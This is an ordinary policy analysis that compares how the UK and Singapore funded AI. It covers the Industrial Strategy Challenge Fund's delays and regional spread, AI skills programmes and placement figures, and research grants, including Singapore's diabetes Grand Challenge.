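#### Where the time went

Asking companies and universities for ideas made the fund more responsive to them, but it was slow. Choosing the Challenges took 38 weeks in the third round, 11 more than in the second. The business case took 33 weeks, more than twice as long as before, even though officials thought UKRI was writing better business cases. Part of the delay arose because the business secretary decided to fund more Challenges without adding public money. UKRI then had to ask industry for larger contributions, which took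 another six weeks.

UKRI was also short of staff. In June 2019, 103 of the 186 posts for running the fund were vacant. UKRI took an average of 37 weeks to appoint a permanent director for a Challenge, although this had fallen to 24 weeks by 2019–20. Some senior business people were annoyed that UKRI dropped their idea after they had spent days in workshops, and its steering board later agreed not to consult on that scale again.

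Companies waited an average of more than 31 weeks between applying to a competition and getting an offer. Among the 236 projects that the National Audit Office checked, the wait ranged from 16 to 53 weeks. Most of this time went on paperwork after UKRI had chosen the winners. UKRI took an average of 154 days (22 weeks) to approve a grant letter after telling a company it had won, against a target of 90 days. Choosing the winners therefore took only about nine weeks. The delay also depended on how quickly partners replied and agreed terms with each other.

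#### How hard it was to win

UKRI funded 699 of the almost 2,700 bids it received in 61 competitions, or about one in four. These figures cover only competitions that its business arm, Innovate UK, managed. Success rates varied widely, and in a little over 40% of competitions there were fewer than two bids for each award, so most bids succeeded. With so few bids to choose from in those competitions, UKRI might have done better to hold back some of the money than to fund weak projects.

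#### Underspending

By March 2020 UKRI had spent £1,024 million of the £1,146 million budgeted to that point, an underspend of 11%. The shortfall grew from 5% in the first year to 14% in the third, and most of it came from new Challenges. Those approved in the third round spent about £14 million of the £87 million set aside for them in 2019–20.

An 11% underspend is not alarming in itself. Research projects often start late, and a fund that must use up its budget by March may finance poor ones. But late projects push costs into later years, when UKRI has other commitments. The pandemic added to this problem, and in 2020–21 UKRI moved £165 million into later years.

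#### Small firms and co-investment

Ministers also raised the amount companies had to contribute. The fund required 45p of private money for each pound of public money in the first round and £1.50 in the third. Between the second and third rounds, small and micro firms fell from 44% to 31% of participants, while large companies rose from 20% to 29%.

The National Audit Office could not show that the matching rule caused this. The third-round sample was still small, and fewer small firms had applied, perhaps because they didn't know about the fund or couldn't spare the time. UKRI found no sign that its reviewers favoured large companies. Still, one would expect this change if higher matching requirements put off firms without cash. In *Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund*, the UK Government's formal reply to Parliament, ministers conceded that the emphasis on co-investment may have made the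 projects less risky than they had intended and favoured established industries.

#### Uneven regional shares

By October 2020, organisations in London and the South East had won 44% of the money, and those in the West Midlands another 19%. The West Midlands received £47 per person, against £5 in Yorkshire and the Humber. The gap is about as wide when the auditors divide the money by the number of claims for research tax credits, so differences in how much research companies carry out don't explain it.

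The figures look worse than they are, partly because the auditors used registered addresses, so money for a laboratory in the north could count towards a head office in London. A few large buildings also strongly affect the regional totals. The Coventry battery centre alone would account for about two-fifths of the West Midlands' roughly £280 million.

The differences between the four nations were smaller, except for Northern Ireland. By May 2021 the fund had committed about £29 per person in England, £28 in Wales, £24 in Scotland and £9 in Northern Ireland. Zakaria and colleagues found that a bidder's region did not affect its chance of success, and attributed the differences to the subjects of the Challenges and where the expertise already was. If so, a government that wants to spread funding more evenly has to consider location when it chooses the Challenges, because it is too late to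 do so when reviewers score the bids.

#### Parliament's response

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that follows up the auditors' work, reported on 30 April 2021 that the fund was "insufficiently focused on what it is expected to deliver", according to Research Professional News' *£3 billion fund “too focused on inputs, ticking boxes and distributing funds”*. The government accepted five of the committee's seven recommendations. It agreed to set out the benefits it expected and explain how it would speed up approvals, involve more small firms and attract bids from more parts of the country.

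It also agreed to review who should own the results. UKRI made no claim on inventions from funded projects, and the committee doubted that this protected taxpayers. A public stake would earn something from the occasional big success, but it would also put companies off and complicate contracts that already took months. Singapore's approach of keeping the results available for research seems a better compromise.

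Ministers rejected the other two recommendations. One was to publish a plan for reaching the R&D target of 2.4% of GDP. The other was to review, by July 2021, the conditions that the business ministry and the Treasury placed on UKRI. The government accepted that these conditions needed attention but wanted to deal with them in that year's spending review. Refusing the review mattered more, because the sequence of four approvals was one cause of the delay. The business ministry sent follow-up letters in July and November, according to UK Parliament's *The Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund*. By then ministers had approved the third-round Challenges, so a faster way of choosing Challenges could only help a later fund.

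That year, a second committee, which oversaw the business ministry, complained instead that the fund was too small and too focused on larger companies in certain regions, according to The Chemical Engineer's *BEIS Committee calls on UK Government to improve industrial policy*.

### The Challenges that involved AI

The fund budgeted £302 million for the "AI and data" Grand Challenge, but most of that was not for AI. Quantum technology received £173 million and secure computer hardware £70 million. Only one of the five Challenges under this heading, next generation services, was mainly about AI, and it had £20 million. The larger sums for AI and robotics came under other headings.

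#### Robotics in extreme environments

Robots for a Safer World was the largest AI-related programme promised in the Sector Deal, and the fund's accounts placed it under future mobility. It ran from 2017 to 2022 with a budget of £112 million, £19 million more than the figure in the deal. Its aim was to send machines instead of people into nuclear sites, offshore wind farms, mines and space.

Part of the money paid for four university research hubs. Manchester and Birmingham led the two on nuclear sites, Heriot-Watt led the one on offshore energy, and Surrey led the one on space. A Bristol team in one of the nuclear hubs flew a drone over the Red Forest near Chernobyl to map radiation. Other grants went to joint projects with companies. In one, nine organisations received £3.0 million towards a £4.2 million system for inspecting and repairing offshore wind turbines with an unmanned boat, drones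 and a robot that crawls over the blades.

By its end, the programme had funded 162 projects and more than 200 organisations, according to UKRI's *Robots for a safer world*. UKRI paid up to 70% of a small firm's costs for early research and up to 25% of a large firm's costs for work close to the market.

UKRI also reports more than £500 million of "industry-matched funding", against the £69 million expected in the deal. This can hardly all be matching in the usual sense, because even if UKRI had given the entire £112 million to large firms at the 25% rate, they would have had to add only £336 million. The total probably includes later investment in the companies, some of which might have been made without the grants.

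#### Next generation services

The £20 million programme for services supported AI in law, accountancy and insurance. It was small, but 73% of the companies and other non-academic organisations it funded had never taken part in a UKRI project. This is a good sign for a programme meant to spread AI beyond technology companies, although some of those new to public funding may already have been using AI.

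#### Early diagnosis

The fund spent more on health data. Its Challenge on early diagnosis and precision medicine had £223 million, slightly more than the £210 million in the deal. The clearest AI component was the £50 million for the five medical imaging centres. Much of the rest was for collecting and linking patient data, which is useful for AI research but also for other purposes. A separate Challenge on detecting disease earlier had £79 million.

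Together, robotics, services and early diagnosis had £355 million, or 12% of the Challenge Fund. These three spent at most that much on AI.

### How long one company waited

A British company that suggested an idea for a Challenge at the start of the third round waited 72 weeks for the government to approve the Challenges. If it then applied for a grant and won, it waited an average of 31 more weeks for an offer. The total wait was about 103 weeks, or almost two years, excluding the time for UKRI to open a competition and for the company to write its bid. With the fastest and slowest grant decisions, the total ranges from 88 to 125 weeks. The 103-week total is approximate because the 31-week average includes projects from earlier rounds.

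A company that joined only when a competition opened waited just the 31 weeks. That figure is the fairer one to compare with Singapore, where companies apply to a scheme that already exists.

| Stage | 100 Experiments | Challenge Fund, third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving the subject | None | 72 weeks |
| Assessing the application | About 9 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Final approval and paperwork | Up to 7 weeks for the next committee meeting | About 22 weeks |
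| Total | 9 to 16 weeks | 103 weeks, or 31 from application |

Singapore and the UK took about equally long to judge an application. The UK process was longer almost entirely because of the time spent approving subjects beforehand and completing contracts afterwards. The true gap may be smaller, because auditors measured the UK times, while the Singapore figures are AI Singapore's own description of a typical case.

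The collaboration lasted nine months after approval, so a Singapore company could have its product about a year after submitting a proposal. By then, a British company that had submitted an idea on the same day would still not know whether the Treasury had approved the Challenge.

### When each procedure suits

100 Experiments suits a company that has a well-defined problem and its own data but no AI engineers. The team can find out within weeks whether a simple model works, and a failed project costs the public at most a few hundred thousand dollars. Light screening and one committee are enough for a risk of that size. This procedure is much less suitable when a solution needs new science, expensive test sites or several companies working together.

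Robots for nuclear sites need all of these. No single company would pay for a radioactive test facility that its competitors could also use. The buyers are often public bodies, such as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which helped to fund the programme. The work takes years, so a few months of careful selection add relatively little time. The Challenge Fund was a reasonable way to pay for it, although robotics did not require the government to take four approvals in sequence.

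AI in law and insurance was a poorer match for the fund. An insurer knows its problems, already has the data and can test software on its own claims. Small grants that individual companies could apply for all year would probably have reached them sooner than a Challenge that needed Treasury approval for £20 million. A joint programme still makes sense for problems that a whole profession shares, such as how to check the advice an AI system gives a client.

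The Singapore scheme would be difficult to copy in a larger country because it depends on publicly employed engineers. To match Singapore's 133 approved projects relative to population, the UK would have needed about 1,500 over six years. Each project takes four to six engineers six months, so the UK would have needed between 500 and 800 engineers and apprentices at any time. A government without them could give companies vouchers to spend with private AI firms, but its own staff would not build up experience from one project to the next, as AI Singapore's do.

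General AI models have also changed which companies need this kind of help. Many tasks that required a custom model in 2018, such as sorting documents or answering customers' questions, can now be done with products that anyone can buy. These tasks no longer qualify under AI Singapore's entry rule, so a similar new scheme should check every year which problems commercial products have started to solve.

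## Training and attracting AI specialists

AI Singapore could take on company projects only as fast as it found engineers, and UK firms and universities were short of them too. A government can train specialists at home through doctorates for researchers, conversion master's degrees for graduates of other subjects, and apprenticeships that pay people while they learn on the job. It can also bring specialists in from abroad, either with fellowships that pay established researchers to work in the country or with visas that let people in without funding them.

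The UK relied mainly on its universities. In an April 2024 letter published by UK Parliament, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, put government spending on AI skills since the Sector Deal at £313 million. Two rounds of doctoral centres accounted for £217 million and fellowships for £66 million. Conversion courses received the other £30 million, about a tenth of the total, although they taught most of the people.

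The table divides each budget by the number of people it supported. The figure for Singapore's apprentices includes only the stipend, not the cost of teachers and computing.

| Route | Time per person | Public cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK doctoral centres | 4 years | £100,000 to £117,000 |
| UK industry-funded master's places | About 1 year | About £3,200 |
| UK conversion courses | About 1 year full time | About £1,800 |
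| Turing AI Fellowships | Typically 5 years | About £2.2 million |
| Singapore's AI apprenticeship | 6 or 9 months | S$24,000 to S$36,000 (£13,000 to £20,000) |

Conversion courses look cheap because most students pay their own fees, and fellowships look expensive because their funding also supports a research team. The table excludes visas because they involve no training and the government gave no cost for them.

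### Doctorates and a target that changed

In the deal, the UK government promised "at least 1,000 government supported PhD places at any one time" by 2025. It would add 200 places a year by 2020 to 2021 and keep raising the number after that. By May 2019 it was instead promising 1,000 new PhDs over five years from 16 doctoral centres. It repeated the new version in its 2021 list of achievements, giving a budget of up to £100 million.

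The first target was for the number of students in training at any one time, while the second was for the total entering over five years. A doctorate at these centres takes about four years, so keeping 1,000 places filled would require 250 new students a year, or 1,250 over five years. The later target required only 200 a year, so the centres would never have more than about 800 students at once. It was a fifth lower than the original, and it also had an end date.

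A second round of centres then filled the gap. Viscount Camrose, a minister, told Parliament in December 2023 that the last of the first 1,000 students had started. The new centres were to take their first students in autumn 2024, and Donelan expected 17 of them to take at least 230 students a year. On these numbers, the centres had about 860 students in autumn 2025, 400 from the first round and 460 from the second. Research councils also pay for AI doctorates outside the centres, so the government probably met its original target. It no longer counts students in that way in its later statements, so they can't be used to check this.

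Camrose also described the first 1,000 PhDs as "already created", but he must have meant PhD places. Students who started in 2023 will finish in about 2027. Even the first group, which started in autumn 2019, would not have finished until 2023, two years after the government dropped the Industrial Strategy. Funding doctorates is therefore a poor way to fix a shortage that ministers want to end within one parliament.

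The public cost in the table is also less than half the full cost. For the second 1,000 students, Camrose reported £117 million from the government and £110 million from industry, universities and other sources, or £227,000 per student. Chemistry World's *Doctoral training receives £1 billion but student numbers to fall by 5%* gives similar figures for EPSRC's doctoral centres in all subjects. The latest round cost £1.09 billion for more than 4,000 students, or up to about £270,000 each. The 2018 round cost £944 million for slightly more students, so the cost per student rose by about a fifth.

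There is little evidence on where the graduates went. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* covers graduates of one of the 16 centres, in biomedical AI at Edinburgh. As of autumn 2025, 42% were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. These percentages would fit a group of 19 people (eight, eight, two and one), which is too few to judge a programme of 1,000.

### Why companies paid for so few master's students

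Under the deal, companies were also expected to fund 200 master's students a year. *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme* (Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues, 2022) counted 125 scholarships and placements over three years. The government paid the Institute of Coding £394,000 to introduce companies to universities. The institute made contact with 442 companies, and 19 of them paid for places, contributing about £1.3 million. Officials had hoped for about £5 million. In its 2021 list of achievements, the government named 18 of the companies but did not say how many places they had funded.

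The pandemic made companies cautious, and they also had no guarantee that the students they paid for would come to work for them. This risk is one of the better arguments for public funding of training, because a company that pays for a student's degree loses its investment if the student joins a competitor, but the country doesn't if that competitor is also in the UK. Several companies told the evaluators that they preferred apprenticeships, which lead directly to employment.

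Campbell-Jack and colleagues reported a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 by dividing the companies' funding by the government's, but both amounts are costs. The benefit would be what the students went on to do, which the evaluation didn't cover. The evaluators acknowledged that companies might have funded some of the places without the programme.

### Conversion courses

The government had more success with conversion courses. From April 2020 the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, funded 28 universities to offer them in AI and data science. The £13.5 million budget included £3.5 million for developing courses and £10 million for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, mainly for women, Black students and disabled students. Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated the programme for the Careers Research & Advisory Centre, a non-profit organisation.

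Universities enrolled 7,604 students, three times the planned 2,500. About three-quarters of those whose first degree was known had studied something other than AI, data science or computer science, and most of those surveyed had been working before they enrolled. But the growth came from international students, whose enrolments rose from about 600 in the first year to 3,100 in the third. UK enrolments fell from 780 to 512 over the same period, and the UK share dropped from 56% to 14%.

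#### Did 2,500 people join the workforce?

The programme originally aimed to add 2,500 skilled people to the UK's AI and data science workforce by autumn 2023. Nobody could measure that in time, so the evaluation used 2,500 graduates as a substitute. The Office for Students nevertheless reports in *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* that the programme exceeded its workforce target, citing enrolments and expected graduates. Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and ICT*, a minister's answer to Parliament, similarly cited 6,300 enrolments as a sign that the programme was addressing the skills gap.

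The evaluation allows a rough estimate of how many graduates found relevant jobs in the UK. Mellors-Bourne expected at least 6,000 students to graduate. In a survey about two months after courses ended, 45% of graduates had a new job or an offer. About 88% of the jobs were related to the course, and 95% of the graduates in work were in the UK. If these rates held for all 6,000, nearly 2,300 would have had a relevant UK job within a few months, and more would have found one later.

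The programme may therefore have reached 2,500, though probably after its deadline and only if international graduates count. The estimate is uncertain because only 265 graduates answered the survey, about a tenth of those eligible, and those with good new jobs were probably more likely to respond.

#### Would they have studied anyway?

Many of these students might have taken a similar course without the programme. Across the UK, the number starting a master's in AI or data science doubled from 3,905 to 7,885 in the programme's first year, and the programme's courses accounted for 35% of the increase. For the second year, Mellors-Bourne credits the programme with 87% of the growth, but this is its whole intake of 2,555 divided by the national increase. The programme's intake grew by 1,162, about 40% of the increase. Even 40% may overstate the programme's effect, because 38% of the students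 surveyed had also applied for another conversion course in a similar subject.

Half of the UK scholarship holders who answered the survey said they would not have enrolled without the money, compared with a quarter of the international holders. One extra UK student therefore cost about £20,000 in scholarships, and one extra international student about £40,000. Course development cost only £460 per student enrolled. The scholarships also seem to have served their other purpose, since 72% of UK scholarship holders were women, against 28% of other UK students. But a government that mainly wants more specialists should pay for new courses first.

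#### Weaker results in the second phase

From 2023 the government restricted scholarships to UK students. UK students made up 34% of enrolments in 2023 to 2024, compared with 20% on similar courses outside the programme, according to the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026). Total enrolments since 2020 have passed 16,300.

Job results were worse than in the first phase, as the table shows.

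| Graduates' situation soon after the course | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New job or offer | 45% | 29% |
| Still looking | 36% | 46% |
| UK graduates with a new job, offer or doctorate | 73% | 53% |
| Working in the UK, among those with a job | 95% | 86% |

The second survey had only 239 usable answers and may have had a different mix of respondents, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of this size. Employers may have become less willing to hire beginners, or the extra graduates may have been competing with each other. Either way, a government can't assume that a shortage it measured in 2017 still exists after helping to train thousands of people.

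Public money for the scholarships ended in 2025, and most universities expect to offer very few of their own. Companies were expected to fund 26 scholarships but funded only 12. The government has since put more emphasis on short courses for the whole workforce. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* reports 1,001,147 completed courses by January 2026. A worker who completes five courses appears five times in that total, and few of these workers will be specialists.

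### Fellowships and visas

The Sector Deal promised an initial ten Turing Fellows. By February 2025 there were 30, all at UK universities, according to the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. Fifteen were mid-career researchers with five-year awards, ten held awards for "world-leading" researchers, and five came from the first round. The original budget of £46 million had grown by £20 million.

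The government wanted the fellowships to attract researchers and to keep them. Its list of fellows gives each person's university but not where they worked before, so it doesn't show how many moved to the UK. A fellowship for someone who would have stayed anyway pays for more research but doesn't add a senior researcher. Holders of five-year awards also have a reason to stay until the money runs out, so where they work two or three years after the awards end is a better test of retention.

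Singapore has tried something similar on a smaller scale. It has awarded four National Research Foundation fellowships for AI to early-career researchers, according to MDDI (2026), and their work is still at an early stage.

The UK raised the annual limit on Exceptional Talent visas from 1,000 to 2,000 and let leading researchers apply to settle after three years. It reserved none of these visas for AI specialists, and a higher limit brings in more people only if applicants were reaching the old one. In 2020 the government replaced the route with the Global Talent visa, which has no annual limit. The number of AI specialists who arrived and stayed would have been a better target than the number of visas available.

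The UK is also trying to recruit people earlier in their careers. In February 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, confirmed plans for a scholarship to bring talented AI students to UK universities.

### Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme

Laurence Liew and his team thought of Singapore's apprenticeship in July 2017, and it was not part of the programme the government had approved, as Liew recalled in AI Singapore's *Let's Hear It from Our AIAP Batch 1 Graduates*. Like the companies it was meant to help, AI Singapore couldn't match the pay at big technology firms. Liew wanted most of the engineers to be Singaporean, but the first recruitment round had produced only one Singaporean hire from more than 300 applications.

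Liew knew that some Singaporeans were teaching themselves AI but couldn't get hired, because employers asked for an AI degree and relevant experience. The apprenticeship was for them. It works like this:

1. Applicants take a technical assessment and an interview.
2. Those who get in spend about two months on further training in AI and software engineering.
3. They spend the rest of the six or nine months on a project for a company or for AI Singapore, under the supervision of full-time engineers. Most of the first group saw a project through from defining the problem to a working product.
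4. At the end they can join the company, AI Singapore or any other employer.

Apprentices do useful work in return for a stipend of S$4,000 a month, and they get the practical experience that UK conversion students often missed. Only about a third of those students had an industry placement, and in both UK surveys more than half of the graduates were dissatisfied with their opportunities to work with industry.

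The drawback is that the programme is small, because AI Singapore can train only as many apprentices as it has projects and supervisors for. The first group had 13 graduates. After five years the total was over 300, and AI Singapore expected to add at least 100 to 150 a year. But the ministry's count in February 2026 was only "over 400", and even its highest figure, close to 500, works out to well under 100 a year since 2023. Growth was slow even though the programme shared an extra US$50 million with the new fellowships from 2022.

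### Checking a placement rate

Advertisements for AI Singapore's apprenticeship, such as *Information Session 2*, a notice for a May 2026 webinar at the National University of Singapore, state that over 90% of graduates move into AI roles within six months. Judging this figure requires knowing who counts as placed, who is included in the total, and what would have happened without the training.

#### Who counts as placed

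Ministers gave Parliament a different figure. According to MDDI, over 85% of graduates took AI engineering-related roles "across the economy" and the remaining 15% joined AI Singapore. With more than 400 graduates, that means about 60 joined AI Singapore and 340 worked elsewhere.

These shares add up to 100%, so they include no one who was unemployed, changed their mind or went back to university. Yet one of the first 13 graduates went on to further study. The ministry also gave no time limit, so its figure may include people who took a year to find a job.

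The advertised 90% probably includes graduates hired by AI Singapore itself. If so, and if they all joined within six months, about 75% of graduates found an AI role elsewhere in that time, which is still a good result.

Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked what share of each group in the past three years AI Singapore or its affiliates had hired, how many of its permanent staff were former apprentices, and how the government made sure that the rate reflected real demand. The reply, MDDI (2026), referred him to the previous day's answer, which gives only the overall figure of 15%.

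When AI Singapore hires its own apprentices, this doesn't show that other employers value the training, because the same public programme pays for both the training and the job. There is nothing wrong with the practice, since these are real engineering jobs. But if the 15% share has been rising, outside demand may be weakening, and only figures for each group of apprentices would show that.

#### Who is in the total

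The rate excludes apprentices who dropped out. If 10% left early, a 90% placement rate among graduates would mean 81% among those who started. The ministry also doesn't define "AI engineering-related", which could cover anything from designing new models to maintaining a database. A stricter measure would include job titles, pay and whether people were still in the field two years later.

#### What would have happened anyway

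AI Singapore selects trainees who have already taught themselves some AI and who pass a technical test and an interview. Employers look for the same qualities, so some of them would have found AI jobs without the programme.

Singapore also funds less selective career-transition courses in information and communications technology. Of the 8,000 people who completed one between June 2022 and March 2025, 44% found new work within six months, according to MOE's *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026). The difference between this rate and the apprenticeship's 90% does not measure the apprenticeship's effect, because the two groups started with different skills and had different training.

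If 60% of the apprentices would have found an AI job within six months anyway, the programme made the difference for 30 in every 100. At S$36,000 per apprentice, each extra AI engineer then cost S$120,000 in stipends. If only 20% would have found an AI job anyway, the cost falls to about S$51,000. Liew's account supports the lower share, since employers had been turning such people away for lack of experience. But that was in 2017 and 2018, and employers may have become more flexible since.

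AI Singapore could answer the question at little cost. It already scores its applicants, so it could compare those who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed, as Howell did with firms that applied for energy grants. It would also need to ask both groups about pay. The Ministry of Education (MOE) doesn't track the pay of people on its career-transition courses because many factors can affect it, but a comparison group would help account for those factors, so they aren't a good reason to leave pay out.

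### Whether trained people leave

Critics of public training object that the country pays and the graduates then leave or join foreign firms. The two complaints need separate answers.

The UK evidence on graduates leaving the country is fairly reassuring. In the first survey of conversion course graduates, only six of those with jobs were working abroad, and all six had been international students. Of the graduates with jobs, 44% had come from outside the UK and most of them were now working there, so the courses had brought more workers into the country than had left. The share working abroad rose to 14% in the second survey, and the true figure may be higher because people who have moved away are harder to reach.

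Training would still be justified if 14% of graduates left immediately. The cost per person who stayed would rise by 16%, to about £116,000 for a doctorate that received £100,000 of public money. It would double only if half of the graduates left immediately. On this evidence, paying people who would have trained anyway is the bigger problem, since it had already doubled the cost of each extra UK student on a scholarship.

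But these surveys cover only the first few months after a one-year course. The objection is stronger for top researchers, who are expensive to train and can find work almost anywhere. The Edinburgh doctoral centre lists EPFL, a Swiss university, among its graduates' employers, but doesn't report how many graduates work in each country.

Singapore has published even less. MDDI did not break down its 400 graduates by country or employer. AI Singapore designed the apprenticeship for Singaporeans, who are probably more likely to stay than people recruited from abroad, but graduates are free to work where they like. AI Singapore named only a few employers for the first group, including the Singapore bank DBS and AI Singapore itself, and these are too few to show a pattern.

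If the aim is more AI work in the country, a job at a foreign firm's local office counts as a success. An engineer who joins Google in London or Singapore pays tax there, works with local colleagues and may later start a company. Both governments also try hard to attract such firms, and UK ministers presented Google's and Amazon's expansion as good news in the Sector Deal.

One of Singapore's main reasons for acting was to help local companies that can't afford AI engineers, and those companies gain little if a multinational hires the people the government has trained. The apprenticeship partly addresses this by placing apprentices on companies' projects, where a local firm can get to know them before other employers make them offers. The share of apprentices who join the company they worked for would show how well this works.

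A government could also require graduates to stay for a few years or repay the cost. This would keep some people in the country, but it would put off applicants with the best alternatives, and it would not help small firms unless it also restricted which employers graduates could choose. Officials should first find out how many graduates leave. Tax records could show whether they still work in the country after one, three and five years, and for what kind of employer, without relying on survey responses.

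## Paying for research, computing power and data

Engineers and company projects also depend on research for methods, computing power to turn those methods into working models, and data for the models to learn from. In 2017 and 2018 both governments spent mostly on research. They ran small experiments with data and treated computing as a facility for researchers to share. Within five years computing had become by far the most expensive of the three for anyone building a leading model.

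### Research grants

The research council EPSRC had 159 grants under its AI heading in 2018, averaging about £520,000 each. UK researchers mostly proposed their own topics, while AI Singapore named the topics and offered fewer, larger awards. The rules for its 2022 call capped each project at S$5 million (about £3 million) over up to five years, including 30% for overheads (AI Singapore, 2024).

AI Singapore would consider only four topics: detecting false information, helping people do several tasks at once, removing a person's data from a trained AI system, and AI for science. The lead researcher needed a strong record of AI publications and a full-time post at a Singapore university or public institute. Companies could join only as collaborators.

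Funded projects had to develop new methods and algorithms, not solutions for a single field. This fits the spillover argument, because a method for removing the influence of someone's data from a model is as useful to a bank as to a hospital. But the same rules invited "multi-disciplinary AI applications", so applicants had to guess how practical a project could be.

The call was slow for a fast-moving subject. AI Singapore opened it on 5 December 2022, released results in February 2024 and expected projects to start that April, according to its *AI Research Grant Call Application Portal is now closed*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days before the call opened. Some topics, such as detecting deepfakes, stayed relevant, but others became outdated. One question under the multitasking topic was how an AI system could brief someone who had stepped out of a meeting. Office software could already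 do this before the grants began. Leaving part of each call open to any topic would have reduced the risk of topics becoming outdated.

Singapore's newer grants are larger. The S$120 million AI-for-Science programme is expected to support up to 20 teams, or about S$6 million each. Johns reports in *Imperial secures two major Singapore grants to drive AI innovation* that two of its first eight projects are together worth nearly S$20 million. One project will train a model on the raw measurements from millions of blood tests, which laboratories normally throw away after summarising them for the doctor. National Research Foundation Singapore also offers smaller grants for exploratory work, so researchers no longer need a large team to apply.

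### The health Grand Challenge

AI Singapore's Grand Challenges set a problem and a numerical target. The first, announced in June 2018, was to use AI to help clinics stop or slow the progression of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and their complications, by 20% in five years. Singapore's health ministry expected about 1.5 million residents to have these conditions by 2020.

AI Singapore's *S$35M research funding to leverage AI to reduce risk of diabetes* (2019) describes the competition. Eleven teams applied, and AI Singapore and an international panel chose three, each of which would get up to S$5 million over two years. After a review, one team would get up to S$20 million over another three years to deliver a national solution. The maximum total of S$35 million was almost a quarter of AI Singapore's original budget.

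One of the three teams, JARVIS-DHL, came from the National University of Singapore and SingHealth, a public healthcare group.

#### From prototype to trial

After a year the team had published at leading AI conferences and built a prototype that estimated a patient's risk of complications over five years. But according to AI Singapore's *Ask JARVIS*, the researchers had found that advancing AI and helping a clinic were different aims, and they planned to give more weight to practical use in the second stage.

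This work produced a tool called PERDICT.AI. A doctor enters a patient's details, and the software searches past records for the 30 most similar patients with diabetes. It shows how many of them developed kidney, eye, foot or blood vessel disease within five years, and how the patient's blood sugar compares with other people's. The tool is meant to persuade patients to take their medicine and change their habits.

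Thirty patients is a small group. If three of them had foot problems, the tool would show 10%, but the true rate among such patients could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. The developers warn doctors not to treat the figure as a prediction for an individual patient.

Eleven doctors tried the tool on invented cases between September 2022 and January 2023. Ong, Ng and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility of a patient similarity-based digital tool for risk communication to patients* that the doctors thought it could help people who were newly diagnosed or had poor control of their diabetes. The doctors also worried that a patient might be falsely reassured by seeing that most similar people kept their feet healthy. The researchers concluded that the tool "requires further work".

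Ong, Ng and colleagues (2025) next studied patients' views in *Patient perspectives on patient similarity-based risk communication for uncontrolled type 2 diabetes*. They approached 93 people at one clinic, and 53 declined, mostly for lack of interest. The other 40 joined a randomised trial, and 18 of them completed a session with the tool and an interview. Some found the comparison with other patients alarming and wanted to catch up with the majority, while others did not care how anyone else was doing. The interviews took place straight after the session, so they can't show whether anyone's health improved.

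A larger trial, with 360 patients, began in July 2024. SingHealth Polyclinics' *Better Risk Perception Via Patient Similarity to Control Hyperglycemia* describes three groups across four clinics. The trial measures patients' understanding of risk, use of medicine, self-care and blood sugar. It was due to end in September 2025, but a copy of its register entry still lists it as recruiting.

AI Singapore's *Personalized Diabetes, hypertension, hyperLipidimia (DHL) Counselling Tool using AI (PERDICT.AI)* lists the tool at technology readiness level 5 on a nine-level scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in use. A level 5 technology has been tested in a realistic setting but is not yet a product. AI Singapore was looking for companies to develop the tool further.

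#### Why nobody can say whether it met the target

The five years of funding that AI Singapore announced in March 2019 would have ended in early 2024, before the larger trial began. Even that trial can't test the 20% target, because it doesn't measure complications. It also has only about 120 patients. If 20% of patients would normally develop a complication during a study, showing a fall to 16% would take about 1,400 patients in each group.

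The timetable was the main problem. Diabetes complications develop over years, so a team would have needed a finished tool in clinics at the start to measure a five-year reduction. Instead, the teams had two years to build a tool and three more to spread it. They could find enough patients, since SingHealth's clinics treat more than 200,000 people with type 2 diabetes a year.

A presentation by Berger (2019) described an even bolder goal for AI Singapore, to halve complications by 2030. But teams could show success through medical outcomes, substitute measures or levels of service, so AI Singapore could report success without showing that complications had fallen. A substitute such as blood sugar would have been a sensible official target, because a trial can measure it within a year and doctors know that it affects complications.

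The challenge produced research, a tool and a proper trial, but the clinics may end up using a different tool. Synapxe, the public healthcare technology company that was, under an earlier name, one of AI Singapore's original partners, plans to bring its own tool for predicting diabetes and high cholesterol into clinics from early 2027. Synapxe's *About Assisted Chronic Disease Explanation using AI (ACE-AI)* presents the same basic idea of giving doctors a personal risk profile for each patient.

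AI Singapore chose more testable targets for two challenges it launched with the defence ministry in December 2022. The first is to build vision systems for self-driving vehicles that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after an attack, such as a misleading pattern on a road sign. The second is to develop materials that are 50% lighter with no loss of function. AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) reports awards of up to S$4 million over three years to five of the 16 teams that applied. A laboratory can check the first target in days, but the second still needs a baseline, because "50% lighter" depends on which material is being replaced.

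### The Alan Turing Institute

The UK put some of its research money into a national centre, the Alan Turing Institute. The AI Sector Deal included £42 million for the institute, which the government had first promised four years earlier, in the 2014 Budget, as five years of funding. The institute opened in 2015 as a data science centre with five founding universities. It added AI to its name and remit in late 2017, after Hall and Pesenti's review.

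That £42 million came to about £8 million a year. Lloyd's Register, Intel, Arm and other partners added money, and eight more universities joined. Most of the institute's researchers kept their university posts and worked there part time. This arrangement connected people across the country cheaply, but it was poorly suited to building large AI systems, which need full-time engineers and a lot of computing power.

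The institute produced useful public work, including guidance, written with the data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. But after ChatGPT appeared, critics asked why the national institute for AI had done so little on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like it. Martin Goodson, a former chair of the Royal Statistical Society's data science section, argued in 2023 that the institute had failed to develop modern AI in the UK. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, made a similar complaint that June.

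The criticism is only partly fair. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is more than the institute's original grant would have provided in ten years. The institute could never have matched that spending, but it could have studied smaller language models from 2019 onwards and warned ministers sooner about what was coming.

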